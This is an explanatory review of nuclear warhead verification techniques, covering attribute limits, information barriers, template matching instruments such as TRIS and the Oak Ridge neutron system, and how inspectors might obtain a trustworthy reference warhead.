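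These conditions ruled out some obvious attributes. Weapon makers are publicly known to add gallium to plutonium metal to stabilise it, so the American team hoped to test for gallium. They dropped the idea after trials on unclassified plutonium known to contain gallium showed no unambiguous sign of it in the gamma-ray spectrum. The team also settled for "absence of oxide" instead of the presence of metal, because no radiation measurement can directly prove that plutonium of unknown shape is metal.

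A numerical limit must also be one that every design the host will declare can meet. It must not be a secret number or give clues to one, and it must allow for shielding that the inspector does not know about.

The 500 g mass limit in the Los Alamos demonstration meets the first two demands because every American plutonium pit passes it and it discloses nothing new. It is the declassified minimum for an American pit, which the US Department of Energy released in 1999 with "no elaboration". Yan and Glaser write that the United States "has classified" this fact, apparently a slip for "declassified". The average mass, and the mass in any particular type of weapon, remain secret.

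Göttsche and Kirchner suggest another possible reason for the low limit. Undeclared shielding can make a measured mass lower than the true one, and a low limit would still let the item pass. Secrecy is the likelier reason, because the figure exactly matches the declassified statement, but the low limit serves both purposes.

The 2 kg limit comes from the Trilateral Initiative, a project of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify plutonium from weapons programmes. In 2001 the project had not yet fixed a mass limit, and Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, expected it to depend on the inventory under inspection. The Russian instrument that grew out of the project later used 2 kg. A limit for one inventory can be stricter than a limit for a whole arsenal,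 because only the items in that inventory need to pass. The American declassification does not show whether every American pit would pass at 2 kg.

Secrecy also shaped the limit on the isotopic ratio. The United States has an unclassified definition of weapon-grade plutonium, but Russia treats its own as sensitive. The American team therefore chose a limit of 0.1, which is not based on either country's definition. This is well above the ratio in American weapon-grade plutonium and well below the roughly 0.25 that Johnson gives for reactor-grade material.

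This distance matters because the gamma-ray lines the instrument uses are weak. Johnson writes that measuring the ratio to within 1 per cent would take prohibitively long, and that in the time available the result might be wrong by perhaps 10 per cent. If 10 per cent is one standard deviation, plutonium with 6 per cent plutonium-240 and a ratio of 0.064 lies more than five standard deviations below the limit, and reactor-grade plutonium lies six above it. A limit of 0.07 would describe weapon-grade material more closely, but the instrument would then reject about one in six measurements of the same plutonium. However, the higher limit also lets through plutonium with up to about 9 per cent plutonium-240.

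The Los Alamos demonstration needed four more limits:

- **Presence.** The instrument looked for gamma-ray lines near 345, 645 and 658 keV, each at least five standard deviations above the background. Johnson counts this among the easy cases, since the limit follows from simple statistics.
- **Absence of oxide.** Neutron output from oxide varies with impurities, grain size and moisture, so the team set its limit after measuring samples of metal and oxide. The instrument reported oxide only if α, the neutron ratio that rises in oxide, exceeded 0.5 and the 871 keV gamma-ray line also appeared. Requiring both signs protects impure metal from rejection, but oxide passes if either sign is missing.
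- **Age.** Plutonium had to date from before 1 January 1997, because a US-Russian agreement has kept plutonium produced since then out of weapons. In August 2000 this meant an americium-241 to plutonium-241 ratio of at least 0.19. Ten years later the same date would correspond to a ratio of 0.94, so the instrument has to know the current date.
- **Symmetry.** No bank of neutron detectors, out of eight around the item, could differ from the average of all eight by more than 15 per cent. The small source 2 cm off centre in the earlier example would use up nearly all of that tolerance.

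### Are the limits too wide?

Kane, Lemley and colleagues (2000), in *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control*, argue that limits of this kind cannot identify a weapon. Their team, mostly at Brookhaven National Laboratory, examined the same six attributes. Weapon designs differ so much, they write, that a range wide enough to include all of them also includes objects that are not weapons. It was originally believed that unclassified measurements could separate the two, which the team calls a "naive hope".

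The size of a plutonium component illustrates the difficulty of setting thresholds. Size would be a revealing attribute, and a detector that moves along the container could measure it. But components come in many sizes, so a single range would have to be very wide to cover them all, while a narrow range for each type of weapon would itself be secret. The parties are left with the attributes they can discuss openly, which describe a weapon most loosely.

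Johnson's own account supports part of the criticism. He says that plutonium from a planned American plant for dismantling pits and converting their plutonium would pass as weapon-grade, sufficiently massive and old, and possibly as metal. Of the properties he lists, only its configuration would distinguish it from an intact weapon component. The symmetry test is the only one of the six that examines configuration, and many ordinary shapes can pass it.

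Göttsche and Kirchner point to a way of setting limits closer to the true value, which is to use a measurement that depends less on the item's shape and shielding. A pass then justifies more confidence. In *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System*, Mitchell and Tolk (2000) tested Sandia National Laboratories' gamma-ray instrument on the solid ball and on a plate 2.3 mm thick. The ball held 2,230 g of plutonium-239, but the instrument estimated only 290 g. The plate held 375 g, and the instrument estimated about 330 g. Any limit low enough to admit the ball would also admit the plate, which holds a sixth as much. If the measurement recovered the true masses, a limit of 1 kg would separate them easily.

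Better instruments cannot remove the rest of the width. Even if mass could be measured perfectly, a single limit for the whole American arsenal would have to be at or below the mass of the lightest pit, and the parties could move it closer to the masses of the heavier pits only by revealing how the designs differ. An agreement that covers a single inventory, as Langner and colleagues envisaged, reduces the variety of designs but still needs a number that the host is willing to disclose. The Brookhaven criticism is therefore valid when attributes are used to identify a weapon, but it is weaker when the parties only want to confirm that a container holds a substantial amount of weapon-grade plutonium.

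### What was built and shown

Several countries built instruments that turn attribute measurements into a pass or fail. Their tests differed greatly in how closely the material resembled a weapon:

| System | Attributes | Material | Result | Outside the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADS, Sandia, 2000 | Plutonium mass and isotopic ratio | Plutonium plate and ball; US weapons and components | Mass about 12% low for the plate and 87% low for the ball; plate's ratio correct | An accurate mass for thick plutonium |
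| AMS/IB, Los Alamos, August 2000 | All six plutonium attributes | Fuel-grade plates, 1.5 kg of oxide, one US pit | Pit had the declared characteristics | Assembled warheads, Russian pits, purpose-built hoaxes |
| AVNG, Sarov, June 2009 | Presence, mass above 2 kg, ratio below 0.1 | Purpose-made plutonium samples on both sides of the limits | Ran in open and secure modes before a joint audience | Weapon components |
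| NG-AMS, US, 2005–2008 | Ratio, mass and age | None named by Yan and Glaser | Simpler computer and battery-free clock worked | No weapon test reported |
| 3G-AMS, US, from about 2009 | Plutonium, uranium and explosive | None named by Yan and Glaser | Still in development in 2014 | Complete system |
| UK-Norway device | Presence and ratio | Cobalt-60 and sodium-22 in a mock bomb | Allowed trials without sensitive material | Plutonium in the mock inspections |
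| INPC system, China, 2011 | All six plutonium attributes | None named by Yan and Glaser | Completed; no measurements reported | No weapon test reported |

The Los Alamos demonstration is the strongest of these tests because it included a real pit. The instrument, the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier (AMS/IB), combined gamma-ray detectors with a neutron multiplicity counter. The Russian visitors first watched the team calibrate it and measure two unclassified items with the readings on display. One was a lopsided stack of plutonium plates with a high share of plutonium-240, and the other was plutonium oxide. These showed the visitors how the instrument handled material that lacked some of the attributes.

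The team then switched to secure mode, which showed only pass or fail results, and measured the pit. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, this confirmed on 16 August 2000 that the pit had its declared characteristics without releasing classified information. The visitors next chose the oxide from the two unclassified items for a second measurement, this time in secure mode, so that they could compare the two results. The team also showed that an attempt to breach the information barrier would shut the system down.

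This was good evidence that one instrument could measure a classified object without revealing its secrets. It was little evidence about error rates, because one pit is too few to estimate how often the instrument would reject genuine pits, and neither unclassified item was meant to imitate a pit.

Langner and colleagues report that during development, both this system and an earlier prototype, which American experts showed at Los Alamos in June 1999, had intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode. The engineers spent a long time looking for the causes because the information barrier hid the diagnostic data as well as the secrets. Langner and colleagues suggest giving the host a private display of error codes, connected through a one-way link so that the inspector can be sure the host is not altering the measurement. They also wanted more computer simulation, since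 it is hard to obtain enough reference materials similar to what the instrument will eventually measure.

The Russian instrument, the AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays), took much longer to complete. VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute in Sarov, designed it with support from Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It was still unfinished when the Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, and work continued under a separate US-Russian agreement on warhead safety and security. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov et al., 2010) describes how the instrument was shown to Russian and American observers in June 2009.

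The choice of samples was the best feature of the AVNG tests. Livke, Hauck and colleagues explain in *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG* that the institute made plutonium samples with masses and isotopic ratios above and below the limits and certified them under Russian measurement rules. Samples on both sides of the limits can reveal an instrument that always shows green, which genuine items alone cannot do. *Testing the AVNG* adds that the team checked the limits with several of these multi-kilogram samples before the observers arrived. But the samples were unclassified, so the tests did not establish how the instrument would perform on a pit with a classified shape.

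Both instruments have to surround the item with neutron detectors. Mitchell and Tolk argue that a counter large enough for a complete weapon would be very big and expensive, and they designed Sandia's Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) to avoid one. TRADS runs on batteries and uses a single germanium detector on a cart, a metre from the centre line of the item. A processor separates secret data from the display. A measurement takes 10 minutes, and a photograph shows the detector beside a W84, an American missile warhead.

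Mitchell and Tolk report that their model reproduced the spectra of many weapons and components well. This supports the method's physics, but the plutonium ball showed that the model can fit a spectrum well even when the estimated mass is not close to the true one. The estimate for the plate hardly changed when they added a second lead sheet 3.2 mm thick or varied the counting time between 100 and 2,000 seconds. TRADS is affected much less by moderate shielding outside the plutonium than by absorption inside it.

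Later American work aimed first to make the equipment easier to trust, then to cover more of the weapon. The builders of the Next Generation Attribute Measurement System (NG-AMS) bought commercial parts without telling the seller their purpose and chose among the parts at random, which makes it harder for anyone to plant a doctored one. They also replaced the battery-powered clock with two weak gamma-ray sources. One decays much faster than the other, so the ratio of their intensities shows the elapsed time.

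Its successor, the Third Generation Attribute Measurement System (3G-AMS), was meant to measure uranium and explosives as well as plutonium. When Göttsche and Kirchner reviewed it in 2014, the uranium measurements were still concepts under research. There had therefore been no test of uranium attributes comparable to the Los Alamos test on a plutonium pit.

Britain and Norway faced an additional restriction, because Norway has no nuclear weapons and Britain could not share sensitive details with it. Their joint device used a germanium detector to test for plutonium and compare its isotopic ratio with a declared limit. For the mock inspections they built a dummy bomb called Odin, which contained cobalt-60 and sodium-22 in place of plutonium. This let them practise procedures and try out the information barrier without handling secrets. But the substitutes were much easier to measure, because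 their main gamma-ray lines are strong and far apart, whereas the plutonium lines near 640 keV overlap. Göttsche and Kirchner describe results from the project's plutonium analysis program as "rather satisfactory", with some bias.

China's system came from the Institute of Nuclear Physics and Chemistry (INPC), part of the country's nuclear weapons laboratory. Yan and Glaser, the first of whom worked at the institute, describe it as similar in function to the AMS/IB. The Chinese team added equipment that adjusts the item automatically and a second symmetry test that uses gamma rays. Both additions could make the symmetry test more reliable, but without published measurements nobody outside the programme can judge whether they do.

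The American and Russian teams had a real site in mind, a large store at Mayak in Russia for plutonium from weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Technical Statement of Work for the Four-Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (2001) described an instrument intended for that store. According to Yan and Glaser, Russia then decided to keep only plutonium there that it had already converted from pits into unclassified forms. The attribute measurements for warhead components were never used at Mayak, and inspectors could no longer establish whether the plutonium in the store had come from warheads.

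## How a template comparison works

A template comparison avoids the problem of setting a limit for each attribute, because the instrument compares the item with a reference item instead. The procedure has six steps:

1. The parties place the reference item in front of a detector, which records its radiation.
2. The instrument reduces the record to a few numbers, such as the counts in a dozen broad energy ranges, or bins.
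3. The parties store these numbers as the template and guard them against alteration.
4. They measure a candidate item under the same conditions, and the instrument produces the same set of numbers.
5. The instrument combines the differences between the two sets into one score, in which a difference counts for less if chance could easily have caused it.
6. If the score is below an agreed limit, the display shows a pass.

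Inspectors can compare an item with a template without interpreting the counts. A bin might hold 20,000 counts from plutonium, americium and gamma rays that lost energy on their way out, and the comparison works without separating them. Shielding that makes an attribute instrument underestimate the plutonium mass doesn't invalidate the comparison, provided it is the same for the reference item and the candidate. The detector can also be simpler, since sodium iodide is good enough for a template of broad bins.

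The item and the template have to be measured under matching conditions. At the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which handles weapon components made of highly enriched uranium, Mullens, Mattingly and colleagues made a separate template for every pairing of component type and container type, and more where the surroundings were very different (*Automated Template Matching Method for NMIS at the Y-12 National Security Complex*). A pit taken out of its warhead also needs its own template, because the explosive and casing no longer absorb part of its radiation.

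### Twelve numbers from a plutonium ball

In August 2017, a Princeton team used a sodium iodide detector to record the gamma rays from a solid 4.5 kg plutonium ball at the Device Assembly Facility in Nevada. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) turn this spectrum into a template of 12 numbers, the counts in each 250 keV bin from 0 to 3,000 keV. They stop each measurement after exactly 262,144 counts, which takes two to three minutes at about 2,000 counts per second. Bins 5 to 8 each hold fewer than 8,192 counts and bins 9 to 12 each hold fewer than 4,096, so more than four-fifths of the counts lie below 1,000 keV.

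The score is the chi-squared statistic:

χ² = Σ (Nᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ, summed over the 12 bins

Here Nᵢ is the candidate's count in bin i and Tᵢ is the template's. Because radioactive decay is random, a count scatters around its average by roughly the square root of that average. For example, a count that averages 20,000 scatters by about 141. Dividing each squared difference by Tᵢ compares it with this expected scatter, so a bin that differs only by chance adds about 1 to the score. The total number of counts is fixed, so the counts in 11 bins determine the twelfth, and the score has 11 degrees of freedom. Repeated measurements of a matching item therefore give an average score of 11.

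The fixed total also means that the score compares the shapes of two spectra and only indirectly their strengths. A weaker item with the same spectrum would take longer to reach 262,144 counts. This would still affect the score, because the detector contains a little thorium for calibration. In the longer measurement, the thorium would contribute a larger share of the counts, and bin 11, which it dominates, would no longer match.

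Glaser and colleagues use a notional limit of 30 and put the chance that a valid item exceeds it at about 0.1 per cent. The chi-squared distribution with 11 degrees of freedom gives 0.16 per cent, and a rate of 0.1 per cent would need a limit of 31.3. Among 1,000 genuine warheads, the limit of 30 would cause 1.6 false rejections on average, with an 80 per cent chance of at least one. An honest host dismantling that many should therefore expect to fail a test at some point, and the parties need to agree beforehand how to handle a failure.

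Inspectors could measure a failed item again and reject it only if it fails twice. If chance alone causes the failures, this reduces false rejections to about 2.5 in a million. But a second measurement also makes a hoax more likely to pass. One that passes a single measurement half the time would pass three times out of four.

Now suppose a candidate gives 3 per cent more counts than the template in a bin of 20,000. The excess is 600 counts, and it adds:

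600² / 20,000 = 18

Because the total is fixed, the other bins lose 600 counts between them, which adds about 1.5 more to the score if the loss is spread in proportion to their counts. The average score rises from 11 to 30.5, and the item fails about half the time. A 1 per cent change in the same bin adds only about 2 and usually goes unnoticed, while a 5 per cent change adds about 54 and almost always makes the item fail. The test is less sensitive to changes in small bins, since a 3 per cent change in a bin of 2,000 counts adds only 1.8.

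The team measured the ball 100 times, and every score was well below 30. This is weak evidence about the false-rejection rate, because a true rate of up to about 3 per cent could still produce no failures in 100 attempts. The team also measured only one object, so the results could not show how much two genuine warheads would differ.

### Why differences between genuine warheads loosen the limit

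Warheads of the same type are not identical. Glaser and colleagues expect manufacturing tolerances, material composition and age to make the scores vary more than counting statistics alone would.

Counting for longer makes this problem worse. Collecting four times as many counts halves the random scatter relative to the count, but a real 3 per cent difference between two warheads remains 3 per cent, so its contribution to the score rises from 18 to 72.

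Suppose some genuine warheads differ from the reference item by 3 per cent in the 20,000-count bin. About half of them would fail at a limit of 30. To bring their false rejections back down to 0.16 per cent, the parties would have to raise the limit to nearly 70. A hoax with a 5 per cent difference in that bin would then pass more often than not, although it would have failed at the old limit more than 99 times in 100. The higher limit would also allow larger differences in bins where genuine warheads hardly vary.

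It is better to loosen the test only where genuine items vary. The designer gives each bin its own tolerance and adds the square of that tolerance to the expected random scatter. Sandia National Laboratories did this in the best-known template instrument, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS).

### TRIS and CIVET

TRIS grew out of routine work at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American nuclear weapons. In 1994, staff there began using a portable Sandia instrument to compare the gamma-ray spectra of pits in containers with certified templates. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) explains how Sandia adapted the method for arms control. Sandia demonstrated the first version at Los Alamos and Pantex in 1997, but it used a laptop that an inspector could not easily examine. TRIS replaced the laptop with a purpose-built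 processor in a welded steel case. One half of the processor handles the secret spectrum and the other handles the keypad and display. During a measurement, only numbered message codes pass between the two halves.

The Pantex practice is good evidence that a low-resolution spectrum can confirm what type of pit is in a container. But this was domestic inventory work, and the operators owned the pits and had no reason to make their own instrument give a false result.

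TRIS first records the background with a tungsten shield in front of its sodium iodide detector. The software then sets the energy scale from two thorium lines, at 239 and 2,614 keV. Next, the instrument measures the item for a fixed time, subtracts the background and sorts the remaining counts into energy groups. Because the measurement time is fixed, TRIS compares the strength of the signature as well as its shape.

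Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, lists 16 energy groups between 80 and 2,750 keV. The 2001 paper gives 17 channels, probably because one of the 16 groups is the sum of two separate energy ranges. The table below gives some of the groups and their tolerances. Its last column shows how much a 3 per cent excess in a group of 20,000 counts would add to the score, taking the tolerance as one standard deviation and ignoring errors in the background and the template.

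| Energy range (keV) | Main contribution | Tolerance | Added to score by a 3% excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 172–198 | Uranium-235 | 1% | 6 |
| 290–350 and 390–500 | Plutonium-239 | 1% | 6 |
| 711–821 | Uranium-238 | 2% | 2 |
| 80–120 | X-rays from uranium and plutonium | 10% | 0.09 |
| 600–711 | Americium-241 | 20% | 0.02 |
| 2,480–2,750 | Uranium-232 | 30% | 0.01 |
| 198–230 | Uranium-237 | Excluded | 0 |

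With no tolerance, the same excess would add 18 to the score in every row. The tolerances are tightest for the main weapon isotopes and wide for americium-241 and uranium-232, whose amounts vary from item to item. The americium group would have to change by about 85 per cent to add 18. Seager excludes one more group, at 160 to 172 keV, because a small error in the energy scale would change its count, which leaves 14 numbers in the comparison. The designers needed a good deal of physics to decide which differences to allow, but inspectors can use the numbers without it.

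TRIS divides the total score by the number of independent values to get the reduced chi-squared, and accepts the item if this is below 4. A genuine item should average about 1. With 14 independent values, the limit corresponds to a total score of 56. If the tolerances correctly describe the variation between genuine items, fewer than one genuine item in a million would exceed this limit by chance. The Princeton limit is equivalent to a reduced chi-squared of 2.7, so Sandia accepted a looser test on top of its tolerances, which favours the honest host.

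Brookhaven National Laboratory had earlier proposed CIVET, which Sastre described in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology* (1988). It used a germanium detector, whose sharper spectrum lets the software compare individual peaks but also contains more sensitive detail that the information barrier must protect.

The CIVET prototype ran on a single custom circuit board with no operating system and gave only a go or no-go result. Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues (2001), in *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements*, explain that four removable cards held all its memory. One carried the program, one the inspector's error-checking data, and one the host's template. The fourth was working memory that lost its contents when the power went off. The processor checked each word of the program against the inspector's card and stopped if they disagreed.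 Russian specialists who reviewed the design listed ways to cheat such a system, such as hiding a radiation source behind a wall or using software that shows a pass when it detects a radioactive label on the item. The 2001 study assessed the electronics and did not test how well the templates matched.

Tewell (2014), in *Template Measurement Approach*, summarises a demonstration at Pantex that tested template matching with Sandia's 1997 instrument, CIVET and a neutron system from Oak Ridge. Different types of weapons and components had clearly distinguishable signatures, but it was very difficult to identify one particular item among others of its type. A template can therefore confirm that an item is of the declared type, but is a poor way to show that it is the same warhead an inspector saw last year. Tewell adds that only measurements on a large population of like and unlike items can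 show how tight a tolerance is achievable. Without those measurements, nobody can calculate reliable error rates for real warheads.

Later work on TRIS concentrated on making the equipment easier to trust. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2010) describes a prototype, NG-TRIS, in which the electronics that sort pulses by energy were moved into the sealed case. The team also found a way to include a programmable chip in the software check, which was not possible with the original TRIS. At the time, the prototype had confirmed spectra only from laboratory test sources, and the team was remaking its high-voltage boards to fix a performance problem. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) reports that NG-TRIS was complete in 2011. The third-generation system still uses gamma-ray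 template matching and a divided processor.

### The Oak Ridge neutron system

Uranium's own gamma rays come mostly from its outer layer, so the Oak Ridge system sends radiation through the component instead. Development began in 1984, according to *Nuclear weapons identification system*, a conference paper from Oak Ridge. The system was first called the Nuclear Weapons Identification System and later renamed the Nuclear Materials Identification System (NMIS).

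A small californium-252 source stands on one side of the container, with up to four detectors on the other. Californium nuclei split spontaneously, releasing neutrons and gamma rays together. The source's housing registers each fission, and the electronics record, to the nearest nanosecond, how long afterwards each detector responds. Gamma rays that pass straight through the component arrive first, followed by fast neutrons. Slower and scattered neutrons come later, along with radiation from fissions that the source causes in the uranium. The signature is the rate of detector counts at each delay, averaged over roughly 100 million californium fissions in a measurement of several minutes. Radiation from neighbouring containers has no fixed timing relative to these fissions, so it contributes little to the signature.

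The californium-252 source emits fewer than 2 million neutrons per second. In *Attributes and Templates from Active Measurements with 252Cf*, Mihalczo and Mattingly (2000) put the dose one metre away at about twice the dose in an airliner at altitude. Pantex approved the source for use on fully assembled weapons, and Y-12 had three of the systems in routine use by 2000.

Mullens and colleagues found the statistics harder than the Princeton example suggests. Positioning the source and detectors by hand introduced variation, and each template came from only about twelve short measurements. Their first method divided each squared difference by the variance seen in those measurements. If the estimated standard deviation is half the true one, a genuine item's squared differences count four times as much as they should. Even twelve fully independent measurements leave the standard deviation uncertain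 by about 21 per cent. Raising the low estimates reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

The team therefore turned to a voting method. For each pair of templates, the software picks out the delays at which the two differ clearly enough to keep the expected error below 1 per cent. At each of these delays, it gives one vote to whichever template is closer to the unknown item. After all pairs have been compared, the template with the fewest votes against it wins. In a trial with four aluminium blocks of different heights, the method identified all four. The votes were unanimous for the two shorter blocks. The two tallest were nearly indistinguishable, and the software told them apart by votes of only 7 to 3 and 6 to 4.

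For components at Y-12, the correct template was usually the better match in every pairing, and ties were rare. But this method finds the nearest template in a library without considering what the item is declared to be, whereas a treaty inspector needs to know whether the item matches its declaration. An object that resembles none of the templates would still have a nearest one. To authenticate a warhead, the instrument also needs a limit on how far the item may be from the declared template, as in TRIS.

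The strongest test of the system was a blind one. In August 1997 the US Defense Special Weapons Agency had Oak Ridge specialists record reference signatures for six types of plutonium component at Los Alamos, then gave them five containers labelled as types A to E. The specialists concluded that all five labels were false:

| Declared type | Identified as |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| B | C |
| C | A neutron source, not a plutonium weapon component |
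| D | E |
| E | D |

All five answers were correct. The system gave the same results with and without the californium source, because plutonium emits enough neutrons of its own. In another blind test, the system distinguished 16 types of weapons and components. These results show that it can detect a swap between types, which an attribute test would miss if both types met the limits. But the false items in the Los Alamos test were other pits and an ordinary neutron source, and none was built to imitate the declared type.

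In 1999 Oak Ridge staff ran a smaller test of whether a template still works when the equipment changes. They measured three highly enriched uranium components before another site shipped them to Y-12, and again on arrival with a different californium source and NMIS unit. Mattingly, Chiang and colleagues (2001) report in *NMIS Experience for Facility-to-Facility Transfer* that the signatures agreed. In an earlier case, military bases sent training parts for the B33 weapon to Y-12 under a declaration that they contained no enriched uranium. The Oak Ridge system confirmed this, as Mihalczo, Paré and colleagues describe in *NWIS signatures for confirmatory measurements with B33 trainers*.

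### Comparing secret dimensions

A template can also use properties that the parties cannot discuss openly, such as the length of a component. They could agree, for example, that the length must be within 2 mm of the reference item's. That rule is the same whether the component is 5 cm or 50 cm long, so it discloses nothing about the length. Kane and colleagues point out that each type of weapon has its own template, so the tolerance does not have to cover several designs.

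Kane and colleagues propose measuring spatial signatures with a gamma-ray detector shielded so that it views only a narrow slice of the container. The detector takes readings at several positions along the container's axis. Counts at plutonium energies rise where the plutonium begins and fall where it ends, so the profile shows the component's length and its distance from the end of the container. Gamma rays of different energies give different profiles, depending on where the materials and shielding lie. The instrument compares these profiles with the template behind the information barrier. A fake would have to produce the right spectrum at every position, which is much harder than producing the right spectrum overall. The method might also link a dismantled component to its weapon by checking that its size has not changed. Kane and colleagues do not report any scans of real weapons.

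High explosive is another candidate for a template, because its amount is hard to measure through unknown materials. Robinson Snowden and Lanza, in *Passive Template-Based Measurement of High Explosives for Future Warhead Dismantlement Verification Regime*, propose using the plutonium's own neutrons to make hydrogen and nitrogen in the explosive emit gamma rays, so the parties would not need to bring a neutron source to the weapon. The instrument would compare these emissions with those from a reference warhead and would not need to calculate the explosive's mass.

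An X-ray image contains the most spatial detail, but two images taken from slightly different angles do not line up. In *Cooperative Verification Using Radiography Behind an Information Barrier*, Little, Weber and Wilson (2015) therefore use software that extracts small distinctive features from each image and compares them without using their positions. They tested it on simulated X-ray images of an electronic timer measuring 10 by 4 by 2 cm. With reference images at every degree of rotation and a test image at 45.5 degrees, the software correctly picked the neighbouring angles as the best matches. It also tolerated moderate blur and noise. Because the software always finds a best match, however poor, the researchers set a limit on the total difference allowed. Every image in this part of the study showed the same timer, so these tests did not show whether the software would reject a good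 imitation.

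## Establishing and keeping a trusted template

A template comparison can show that two items are alike, but not that either one is a warhead. If the reference item is a hoax, every copy of it passes and every genuine warhead of the type fails. The host could then hand over copies, get credit for each one and keep the real warheads. A better detector would only confirm the match more precisely. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues note in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that even if every item a host ever declared were identical, all of them could be equivalent to an empty container.

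If the parties mistakenly take the reference item from the wrong variant of a warhead, genuine items start to fail and the host has good reason to complain. Deliberate fraud is harder to detect because every item passes and nobody has a reason to recheck the template.

Vavrek and colleagues leave the problem open because they think a complete answer would require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile. Later designs still assume a genuine reference item is available. Kowitt and colleagues rely on "situational context", meaning the circumstances in which inspectors obtained the item.

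### Taking a warhead from a deployed missile

Hecla and Danagoulian (2017), in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, describe the usual proposal. Inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base and pick one warhead at random from a missile. The two parties take joint custody of the warhead, bring it to the dismantlement site, and compare later items with it. The argument for trusting this warhead is that a country's nuclear deterrent depends on having real warheads on its missiles.

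Kane and colleagues assume only that "some of the devices found at deployment sites would be working weapons". This weaker assumption is easier to believe, but it does not justify trusting any single item.

A host could replace one in ten of its deployed warheads with dummies and lose little deterrence, because an adversary that cannot tell them apart has to treat them all as real. It could keep the displaced warheads in an undeclared store. Under a ceiling on deployed weapons, each dummy would count toward the limit, but the host might accept that for a chance to corrupt a template used to verify hundreds of dismantlements.

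The host would also know the result of the draw before it had to do anything else. If the inspectors picked a real warhead, the host could submit real warheads from then on and nobody would learn of the attempt. If they picked a dummy, the host could start building copies of it. Inspectors can make this gamble riskier by returning later to pick another warhead, since a genuine one would not match the false template.

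The host may find it easier to swap the warhead after the draw than to deploy dummies. The host's crew has to take the warhead off the missile, probably under a cover, and the inspectors are not allowed to handle it. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) proposes that both parties accompany the warhead and use tamper-proof seals. The National Academies' *Nuclear Weapons* (2005) describes custody that begins when the crew removes a weapon from its missile or aircraft and places it in a tagged and sealed container. The tag identifies the container, and the seal shows whether anyone has opened it. Neither can reveal a swap made before the inspectors applied them, so the inspectors need an unbroken view of the covered warhead from the moment they choose it.

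The reference item must be in the same state as the items compared with it. Engel and Danagoulian want to compare pits, because high explosive blocks their neutron beam. They cite a public estimate of about 6.5 cm of explosive in a Soviet design, which would weaken the beam about a thousandfold. Someone therefore has to take the reference warhead apart without giving the host a chance to substitute another pit.

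Hecla and Danagoulian suggest curtaining off an area in the middle of a hall, so that nobody can bring objects in or take them out unseen. Behind the curtain, the host dismantles the reference warhead and a candidate. It puts the two pits in marked, opaque boxes and the other parts in unmarked ones. The inspectors then use a Geiger counter to check that the unmarked boxes contain nothing radioactive. This works for a weapon whose only radioactive part is the pit. Most modern designs also have a second stage containing nuclear material, which would need its own marked box and reference item.

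A deployed item is therefore likely, but not certain, to be authentic. This presumption weakens as the state's hidden reserve of spare warheads grows. It is also less helpful for aircraft weapons. The National Academies count bombs stored at air bases as operationally deployed, but inspectors would have to pick one from a bunker, and it is much less clear that the host depends on that particular bomb.

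### Drawing several warheads

Hecla and Danagoulian recognise that one warhead may not be enough, and suggest taking several from different missiles and comparing them with each other. Suppose that 10 of 100 deployed items are hoaxes, that the hoaxes all match each other, and that the instrument always distinguishes them from real warheads. The chance that five random draws are all genuine is:

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 58.4%

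The chance that all five are hoaxes is:

(10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 0.0003%

In the remaining draws, about 42 per cent, the five include both kinds and the comparison exposes a difference. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of draws:

| Warheads drawn | All genuine | Both kinds | All hoaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | – | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 18% | 0.9% |
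| 5 | 58% | 42% | 0.0003% |
| 10 | 33% | 67% | Less than 1 in a trillion |

With one draw, the host has a 10 per cent chance of success and no immediate risk of exposure. With two, its chance of success falls below 1 per cent. With five, its chance of success is about 3 in a million, and its risk of exposure rises to 42 per cent.

When the warheads don't all match, the comparison does not reveal which of them are real. The inspectors could trust the larger group, but hoaxes would form the majority in about 0.7 per cent of five-item draws. Stopping to investigate would be safer. The mismatch could have an innocent cause, such as a measurement error or missiles that carry two variants of the warhead. Five items make ten pairs, so if each comparison wrongly fails 0.16 per cent of the time, up to 1.6 per cent of honest draws would produce a mismatch.

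These results depend heavily on the share of hoaxes. If 50 of the 100 items were hoaxes, all five items drawn would be hoaxes 2.8 per cent of the time. If 90 were hoaxes, the figure would be 58 per cent, and if all were, the five would always match one another. Comparing several warheads protects the inspectors against a minority of hoaxes, but they still need the deterrence argument to rule out a majority.

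The National Academies give a formula for the chance of finding at least one false item in a sample that is small compared with the total:

P = 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

Here F is the share of false items and n is the number inspected. A 90 per cent chance of finding at least one false item requires 22 inspections if 10 per cent of the items are false, 45 if 5 per cent are, and 230 if 1 per cent are. Few governments would take 22 warheads off their missiles for this purpose. Samples of that size are more realistic for warheads in storage, which are not on alert.

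### Using statistics from a store

Kane and colleagues propose a second source for the template. The parties would measure many items in a weapons store that look identical and that the host declares to be of the same type, then derive the template from the combined measurements. This would not disturb the deployed force, and it would also show how much items of one type vary, which the parties could not learn from a single reference item.

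The method assumes that most of the stored items are genuine. A host could defeat it by filling the store with identical hoaxes, and their close agreement would make the resulting template look unusually reliable. The deterrence argument does not rule this out, because stored items are not ready for launch.

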